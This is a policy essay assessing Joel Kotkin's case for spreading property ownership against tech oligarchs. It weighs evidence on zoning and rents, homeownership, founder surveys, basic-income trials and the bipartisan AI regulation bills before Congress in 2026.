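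In 2016 Auckland also allowed denser housing on about three-quarters of its residential land. Ryan Greenaway-McGrevy combined rents from other places in New Zealand to estimate what Auckland's rents would have been without the reform. He found that after six years, rents for three-bedroom homes were more than a fifth below that estimate. Economists Cameron Murray and Tim Helm dispute how much extra building the reform caused. The same plan also released land on the city's edge, so density may not be the only reason rents were lower.

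Other reforms had less effect. Yonah Freemark found that when Chicago allowed larger buildings near transit stations, property prices rose but permits for new homes did not increase over five years. Santosh Anagol and colleagues estimated that a large reform in São Paulo would eventually add 1.9 percent to the housing stock and cut prices by only 0.5 percent. Permission to build more can raise a plot's value immediately, but homes become cheaper only when enough people build. Kotkin is therefore right that changing zoning may not be enough, but wrong to conclude that more density makes housing more expensive.

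### The dispute with David Henderson

Kotkin's quarrel with libertarians over housing is mainly about who gains from density. In March 2022 he accused them of joining YIMBY campaigners, planners and financiers in a plan to leave most people renting small apartments. He argued that large landlords would profit from a "rentership society" in which people rent for life. Most libertarians had little to say about the rules against building on the edge of cities. As evidence of the campaigners' aims, he quoted one in California who liked density partly because it "promotes collectivism".

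The economist David Henderson replied a few days later on Econlib. He found it odd to call opponents of zoning allies of monopoly, since zoning restricts the supply of housing. He wrote that developers were making money from California's new housing law by building more homes, and that the added supply would lower prices or at least slow their rise. Kotkin might be right that libertarians neglected restrictions on building at the urban fringe, he argued, but then they should oppose those restrictions as well as zoning. Henderson dismissed the remark about collectivism as guilt by association, and pointed out that people could still choose to buy homes, and more easily if prices fell.

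Henderson has the stronger argument about supply, because keeping a ban on fourplexes in Los Angeles does not make it easier to build a house in Fresno. Kotkin has a stronger point about ownership, which Henderson mostly passes over. An apartment block with one landlord and a hundred tenants may lower rents, but it adds nobody to the yeomanry. The same block could have a hundred owners if the developer sold the apartments individually, so Kotkin should care about who owns the new homes rather than how close together they are. Zoning can also hinder small owners, for instance by forbidding a family to build a second home on its plot and rent it out.

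Recent figures do not support Kotkin's emphasis on large landlords. Investors bought 534,000 American homes in 2025, or 11.3 percent of the market, according to HousingWire's *Realtor.com report finds investors bought 534K homes in 2025* (2026). Counts vary with the definition of an investor. Diduch (2026), in *Investors pull back from housing market as political, economic pressures mount*, reports more than 236,000 purchases in the first quarter of 2026 alone, nearly 23 percent fewer than a year before. Finkelstein (2026) reports in *Cotality* that the largest investors are the smallest group of these buyers and were pulling back before Congress passed the ROAD to Housing Act, which curbs purchases by institutions. Small investors are still buying heavily, according to Once (2026) in *Small investor home buying hits 15-year high amid policy shift*. A landlord with three houses is the kind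 of small-property owner Kotkin admires, but each house such a landlord buys may leave someone who hoped to own a home renting instead.

### Is ownership shrinking, and does it change how people behave?

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Housing Vacancies and Homeownership* put the U.S. homeownership rate at 65.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as a year earlier. Kotkin's figure for 1962, in the middle of the period he wants to recover, is 63 percent, so the technology companies have grown to their present size without a large fall in homeownership.

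The official homeownership rate hides many people without property. It is the share of occupied homes with an owner living in them, so a 30-year-old in a parent's spare room does not lower it. Hembre and Horowitz (2026), in *Why the US Homeownership Rate Looks Higher Than It Is*, counted people instead and found that only 53 percent of adults own a home. Ownership has fallen most among young people. Kotkin reports that the rate among Americans aged 25 to 34 fell from 45.4 percent in 2000 to 37 percent in 2016. According to Once in *First-time buyer share inches up as cash purchases hit record* (2026), a survey by the realtors' association found that the median age of first-time buyers in 2026 was 40 and that the share of cash purchases was the highest so far.

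Buying a home seems to make people more active in local politics. Andrew Hall and Jesse Yoder (2022) matched property deeds to voting records for more than 18 million people in Ohio and North Carolina, and followed the same people before and after they bought. New owners voted more often in local elections, and the increase was almost twice as large when a zoning question was on the ballot. A smaller experiment in Tulsa, Oklahoma, used a lottery to offer some low-income renters help with saving for a house, but Gary Engelhardt and colleagues found no clear increase in political involvement among those who bought because of that help.

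Kotkin would welcome the first result, but owners often vote to keep other people out. *How the Gentry Won*, a recent article in the Texas Law Review, reports a broad academic consensus that land-use rules have become much stricter since the 1970s and now restrict building far too much. It describes how homeowners use the small local governments they dominate to block new construction, partly to protect the value of their houses, which hold most of their wealth. The people Kotkin relies on to resist the oligarchs therefore have a financial reason to resist new owners too. He wants houses to be cheap enough for the young to buy, which conflicts with his wish for them to be the main store of middle-class wealth.

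Kotkin has less evidence that owning property makes people support markets. He cites a 2016 poll in which 44 percent of American millennials favoured socialism, but does not compare owners and renters of the same age. Young people might dislike capitalism because they can't buy a house, or for reasons unrelated to housing.

### Moving Amazon without changing who owns it

Amazon's search for a second headquarters is a good test of whether moving jobs spreads power. In November 2018 the company decided to split the headquarters between New York and the Washington suburbs. Kotkin objected in New Geography's *Jeff Bezos Is Right at Home in the D.C. Swamp* that Amazon's office staff, half of whom earned less than $100,000, would live better in a cheaper city such as Indianapolis, Dallas or Columbus. He disclosed that he had worked on Kansas City's bid. UnHerd (2018) also described the decision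 as a missed chance to spread economic power around the country.

Amazon soon did part of what Kotkin wanted. In February 2019 it abandoned its plans for New York, giving up incentives that he puts at $3 billion in *Twilight of the Oligarchs?*. That May, Kotkin reported that Amazon was expanding in Nashville and near Washington, and was said to be moving employees from Seattle to the suburb of Bellevue. These moves may have helped some employees buy homes, and they brought business to the places that gained offices. But they didn't change who owned Amazon or reduce its power to set terms for the merchants on its site.

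If Amazon had chosen Columbus for its headquarters, it might have gained more power there than it could have in New York. Kotkin's column calls the company "totally dominant" in Seattle, where the median home cost $739,600. A homeowner in a town with one dominant employer may be less independent than a tenant in a city with many employers, because changing jobs could mean selling the house. Amazon could already extract large tax breaks from local governments while it was choosing a site. Kotkin put New York's at nearly $50,000 a job, and Fortune (2018) described a long history of such deals.

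Remote work fits his argument better, since an employee can live in a cheap town and still change employers without moving. Cox and Kotkin correctly predicted in 2021 that people would do at least 20 percent of all work from home after the pandemic. Knowledge at Wharton puts the share at about 28 percent of American working days, little changed in two years. But in 2020 Kotkin pointed out that remote work creates an enormous market for video calls and online collaboration, and that the wider move online benefits the largest technology firms. San Francisco's technology companies can therefore earn more even as employees leave the city.

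Data centres spread even less control than offices. A data centre may bring a rural county tax revenue and construction work, but it needs few staff once built. The company that owns it can decide from anywhere who may use its computers and what they will pay.

Some technology billionaires are now planning towns. Kotkin's 2025 report lists projects by Elon Musk in Texas, Bill Gates in Arizona and a group of Californian investors in Solano County, north-east of San Francisco. He presents them as signs that Americans may again be founding cities, and says older planned communities such as Irvine have already shown that the model works. The Solano project is not the low-density suburb he usually recommends. SSRC's *Clear a path for sweeping urban experiments such as California Forever* describes apartments far from existing jobs, and an effort to apply research that finds people are more productive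 when they live and work close together. Kotkin cites other research that finds no strong link between density and productivity. Residents who buy their homes will gain some independence, but the investors will have chosen the site and the plan, and will profit from selling the land.

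## How does his programme differ from progressive and libertarian ones, and who would support it?

Like progressives, Kotkin opposes concentrated power in technology, and like libertarians, he distrusts officials, but he relies more than either on turning people into owners. Many voters in both parties now dislike the AI companies as much as he does, but the main AI bills in Congress would regulate those companies, not break them up or spread their ownership. His sharpest disagreement with progressives is over money for people who lose their jobs. In *There is nothing progressive about a universal basic income*, Kotkin (2022) rejected regular cash payments to everyone, whereas the Economic Security Project, an American advocacy group, campaigns for a guaranteed income.

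| | Kotkin | Progressives | Libertarians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | In 2024 he suggested "perhaps" treating the largest companies as utilities and limiting their acquisitions. | Tim Wu, in *The Age of Extraction*, would break up some platforms and regulate others as utilities. | Thomas Hazlett opposes both remedies, because he expects regulators to protect established companies. |
| Housing | With Wendell Cox, he would open inland California to new suburbs. | Zohran Mamdani ran for mayor of New York in 2025 on freezing regulated rents and building 200,000 affordable homes. | David Henderson would lift limits on building both in cities and at their edges. |
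| Income for people displaced by AI | Kotkin wants jobs and opposes a basic income. | The Economic Security Project supports a guaranteed income. | Long before AI, Milton Friedman's *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) proposed cash for anyone below a set income, in place of other welfare. |
| Role of the state | In *Is the California Dream Finished?*, he and Marshall Toplansky want looser business rules and a state-led push for jobs and homes inland. | Michael Eby, in his review of Wu, wants public ownership of digital infrastructure. | Friedman would usually put up with a private monopoly before letting government regulate or run it. |

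### Where he agrees with progressives

Kotkin often sounds like a progressive when he writes about technology companies. In 2019 he welcomed Elizabeth Warren's and Bernie Sanders's attacks on them and endorsed progressive complaints that they fight unions, hoard cash and pay little tax. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (2025) uses much the same language, describing a "tech oligarchy" using AI to cement its position. The report argues that whether ChatGPT is useful matters less than whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society. But the institute wants the public to reject large-scale AI as the industry is now building it, and Kotkin has never gone that far.

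Both sides also admire the decades after 1945. The economist Paul Krugman (2026) argues that extreme inequality will magnify the damage AI does, and contrasts today's America with that of the 1950s and 1960s, when taxes were strongly progressive and antitrust policy was robust. Kotkin admires the same years for their cheap houses and new roads. He wants to bring back the antitrust policy, but his remedies don't include the strongly progressive taxes.

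Kotkin disagrees with progressives about dense housing, climate rules that raise costs and, above all, welfare. In his October 2026 essay for spiked, he writes that Mamdani, a democratic socialist, seems to believe in competition about as much as the oligarchs do.

### Oligarchical socialism

*America is Moving Toward an Oligarchical Socialism* (Kotkin, 2018) predicts a bargain between the corporate and socialist wings of the Democratic Party. Technology companies rely on gig workers and low-paid warehouse staff, many of whom get few benefits from their employer. Under the bargain, the state would support these workers with income guarantees, housing subsidies and free health care. The companies would keep their cheap labour, middle-class taxpayers would cover much of the cost, and the recipients would get by but never save enough to buy a home. Kotkin cites the political scientist Jeffrey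 Winters, who observed that the very rich have kept their share of assets even in Sweden and Finland. In a passage from the 2020 book quoted by the conservative magazine Chronicles, Kotkin writes that such redistribution would not "threaten the dominance of the oligarchs".

In his 2022 essay, Kotkin adds that earned income gives people power over their lives while "the dole nurtures dependence". He also names the former senator Phil Gramm and the economist John Early as free-marketeers who want larger transfers, which is almost the opposite of their position. In *The Myth of American Inequality* (2022), written with Robert Ekelund, they argued that official figures exaggerate inequality by leaving out most existing transfers, and they blamed those transfers for drawing people out of work.

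Kotkin's claim that the middle class would pay is hard to settle. His example is Andrew Yang's 2020 presidential campaign promise of $1,000 a month for every adult, at an estimated cost of $2.8 trillion a year. Yang wanted to fund much of it with a 10 percent value-added tax. Counting only that tax, most middle-class people would have gained, because an adult would have to spend $120,000 a year on taxed goods to pay $12,000 in tax. But Americans spent only about $14 trillion on consumption in 2019, so the tax could have raised at most half the cost, and the middle class might still have lost overall, depending on who paid the rest.

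AI creates a bigger problem for his argument. In 2022 he proposed work as the alternative to a basic income, citing a shortage of 240,000 welders and as many as 600,000 new manufacturing jobs that employers would probably fail to fill. If AI makes most people economically unnecessary, as he warned in June 2026, they will not find the jobs he was counting on, and owning a house will not replace their wages. Kotkin has not said how an analyst who loses her job to AI would pay her mortgage if the skilled trades cannot absorb her.

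### What Ferenstein's founders said

Kotkin's favourite evidence that the oligarchs want this future comes from the technology journalist Gregory Ferenstein. He cited it in 2018, 2022, 2025 and June 2026, each time saying that Ferenstein had interviewed 147 founders of internet companies.

Ferenstein's survey was mostly an e-mail poll. He writes in City Journal that he contacted thousands of founders picked at random from Crunchbase, a database of start-ups, and that his final sample had 147. Even if "thousands" means only two thousand, that is about 7 percent of the founders he contacted. He spoke separately to a few famous figures. When he discussed an earlier stage of the poll at Brookings (2016), he had 129 founders and a comparison group of 595 Americans, so the answers are now about ten years old.

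Kotkin quotes Ferenstein's sentence about a small slice of talented people producing more and more of the wealth while everyone else lives on gig work and government aid. The sentence summarizes the most common answer Ferenstein heard about the "(very) long run". Kotkin's 2018 and 2022 columns present this as what "most" founders believe. They omit the time scale and the fact that many of the founders expected this economy to bring most people unprecedented prosperity. Ferenstein's separate questions about inequality reached only 12 to 14 founders. In 2025, Kotkin added that Ferenstein had found little interest in spreading entrepreneurship, although Ferenstein's article reports founders saying that everyone can try to be an entrepreneur.

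A later survey that Kotkin does not cite in these columns supports him better. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, approached 4,245 founders and chief executives in February 2017 and received 691 replies, a response rate of 16 percent. Most wanted the government to redistribute income but not to give workers more control:

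- 83 percent supported higher taxes on people earning over $1 million a year, and 76 percent on those earning over $250,000.
- 82 percent supported universal health care even if it meant higher taxes.
- 82 percent wanted the government to make it easier to fire workers.
- 74 percent wanted unions to have less influence, compared with 33 percent of Democrats among the public.

This is close to what Kotkin means by oligarchical socialism, except that he says the oligarchs "have no intention of paying for this themselves". The founders said they would pay, but agreeing to a tax in a survey does not commit them to paying it. The survey's redistribution questions did not cover a basic income, and the typical respondent ran a company with about 100 employees, so the survey cannot show what Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk wants.

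Musk has predicted a "universal high income" in a world without jobs, according to an article on the Economic Security Project's website. Sam Altman proposed a specific plan in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), under which large companies would give up shares worth 2.5 percent of their value each year for distribution to every adult. After ten years the public would own about 22 percent of each company. Kotkin has proposed nothing that would shift as much ownership of the technology companies, although even under Altman's plan millions of small shareholders would struggle to outvote a founder.

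### Can transfers, unions or public ownership shift power?

Some on the left share Kotkin's suspicion of a basic income. In *Beyond Redistribution*, published by the Law and Political Economy Project, Liu argues that technology bosses who promote a basic income present job losses as inevitable and say nothing about who controls technology, production and data.

Other progressives see cash as a source of bargaining power, because people with some income can turn down a bad job. In his 2022 essay, Kotkin reports that workers after the pandemic were reluctant to accept low wages or gig work, but he treats this as a loss of motivation. A large trial that Altman helped to fund gives some support to each side. It paid 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients of the larger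 payment worked about 1.3 hours a week less, which is far from giving up work. Alexander Bartik and colleagues found that the recipients' assets grew but their debts grew too, leaving their net worth almost unchanged, so the money did not make them owners.

Kotkin himself expects transfers to threaten the oligarchs eventually. His 2022 essay ends by predicting that people who depend on transfers will keep demanding more, perhaps until they confiscate the fortunes of Silicon Valley. If he is right, a basic income would change the distribution of power.

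Another progressive argument is that the companies still need customers. Reich (2026), in *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, asks who will pay for AI products once AI has destroyed millions of jobs. Kotkin, by contrast, wrote in 2025 that today's oligarchs, unlike earlier capitalists, can do without a prosperous mass market. He gave no evidence for this, and it is hard to reconcile with the fact that their companies sell advertising, phones and groceries.

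Kotkin complains that Apple and Amazon suppress unions, but he gives unions no role in his remedies. Yet unions can change how companies use AI without owning them. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days and won a contract under which studios cannot make writers use AI. The founders' hostility to unions in the 2017 survey also suggests that they feared unions more than taxes.

Public ownership has a longer record. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue in a state fund since the 1970s and has paid residents a yearly dividend from it since 1982. Residents share in an asset that no oligarch controls. But in 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, a decision that would not have affected a family's own shares or house.

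### The class argument against libertarians

Kotkin complains that libertarians have forgotten which voters support free markets. In March 2022, he argued that a market economy in a democracy needs a large class of people who do well out of it, and that small-property owners have traditionally been that class. He cited an OECD report finding that house prices in rich countries had risen three times as fast as median incomes over two decades. In his view, as fewer people can buy a home or keep a business going, fewer have a reason to defend markets. He noted that Sanders easily won voters under 30 in the 2016 and 2020 primaries. On this view, libertarians who defend a monopoly in the name of free enterprise are helping to destroy support for free enterprise.

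But small owners do not always want open markets. In the 1930s, independent grocers and wholesalers lobbied for the Robinson-Patman Act, which limits the discounts suppliers may give large chains. A larger yeomanry would probably defend property, but it might well ask for protection from cheaper competitors.

Kotkin still values libertarian ideas. He credits libertarians with the best criticism of wasteful public transport, sports stadiums and government pensions, and calls them "so valuable in ferreting out government cronyism".

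Libertarians could also criticise Kotkin's own programme. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire their own regulation and shape it for their benefit, and Hazlett's history of American regulators makes a similar argument. Friedman concluded that a private monopoly, if people could tolerate it, was usually a lesser evil than a regulated or public one, partly because he expected changing conditions to undermine it sooner. Kotkin would reply that Google and Facebook bought the companies that might have undermined them.

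AI companies are trying to influence the rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that Anthropic had circulated a draft federal bill to lawmakers. He judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill requiring independent audits of large AI developers, and thought it might make dangerous models legally harder to stop. The draft fits Stigler's theory only in part, because Stigler expected companies to seek rules that keep competitors out, whereas Hashim complains that Anthropic wanted light rules for itself. Anthropic had not captured Congress either, since less than two months later members had produced two bills stronger than any before.

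### An alliance against the oligarchs

In 2019 Kotkin thought that left and right were both turning against the technology companies. Progressives objected to how the companies treated workers, and conservatives to how they treated conservative users. He wrote that the oligarchs had made a remarkable range of enemies, "whatever the kind of poison being prescribed". He recalled that both parties had helped to curb the tycoons of the Gilded Age.

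In June 2026, Kotkin saw the backlash against AI spreading further. Trump's nationalist supporters and the socialist wing of the Democrats both resented the companies' use of cheaper migrant labour, and opposition to data centres had reached Idaho as well as California. By October he was less hopeful about the politicians. He called Trump "cowed" and argued that the industry outside defence and space remained mostly Democratic. Employees of leading AI companies had given Democrats $2 million, almost ten times what they gave Republicans.

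Kotkin is broadly right about tech workers' politics. Fortune (2025) reported that almost seven in ten Silicon Valley voters opposed Trump, even as tech bosses moved right. But employees' donations are a poor measure of the industry's influence. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors and executives, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates of both parties.

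The word "cowed" is less convincing. Trump officials had dismissed security risks from AI for months, but *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift among them after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. By December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the administration was in effect requiring companies to get approval before releasing advanced models, and had given developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

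Polls support Kotkin's view that hostility to tech crosses party lines. He cites Pew figures in which barely 10 percent of Republicans, Democrats and independents alike see social media positively, and the December poll reported by Hashim and colleagues found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. It is less clear whether voters object to oligarchs. Talking Points Memo's *AI, 'Populism' and the Centibillionaire Shangri-La* suggests that AI has become a symbol of rule by a few billionaires, but calls the connection uncertain because people also worry about jobs, electricity prices and human extinction. Separating Instagram from Facebook would not address the fear of extinction. The public may even favour the income support that Kotkin rejects. His 2022 essay reports that about half of Americans would support paying roughly $2,000 a month to people who lose their jobs to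 robots.

Opponents of data centres have had the most practical success. Data Center Watch, a research project, counted $64 billion in American projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Republicans made up 55 percent of the officials who had publicly opposed large projects in their districts. City Journal, which is critical of the movement, reports that protesters stopped a data centre in New Brunswick, New Jersey. It also reports that Sanders called for a national moratorium, while Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed letting local communities veto projects.

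People can unite to block a data centre without agreeing on what should happen next. Blocking one also does little to weaken Amazon, Microsoft or Google, because their existing data centres become more valuable if nobody can build new ones. Kotkin should recognise the method, because homeowners use the same local vetoes to keep out new houses.

### Agreeing on a remedy

Left and right have sometimes agreed on remedies close to Kotkin's. In January 2022 the Senate Judiciary Committee voted 16 to 6 for a bill by the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican Chuck Grassley that would have stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products over those of other businesses. The full Senate never voted on it. Congress has, however, passed the ROAD to Housing Act, including its limits on institutional investors. Warren and the Republican Tim Scott wrote the Senate's original version.

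On AI, the alliance has mostly asked for safety rules. In a September letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the left-leaning Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate for binding government standards and independent audits. The letter does not mention monopoly or ownership. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that three senators wanted different measures that month. The Republican Kennedy wanted a kill switch, Sanders a ban on superintelligence, and the Republican Josh Hawley a safety bill. None of the proposals had a timetable for a vote. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 House bills had reached the floor.

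The FRONTIER Act shows how hard it is to hold such an alliance together. It began as part of a longer draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed that draft. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the narrower bill in July with four co-sponsors from both parties. By December Trahan had revised it, and Obernolte had not formally joined the new version.

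Hashim and colleagues count three serious AI bills in Congress as of 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan, a Democrat | It sets no binding federal safety standards. |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. |
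| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and the regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow. |

None of these central provisions would split a company or widen its ownership. The provisions would rely on the kind of officials Kotkin distrusts, and a licensing system could favour the large companies that can best afford to comply. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control Congress from January, but a bill would normally still need some Republican votes to pass the Senate. So far only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor.
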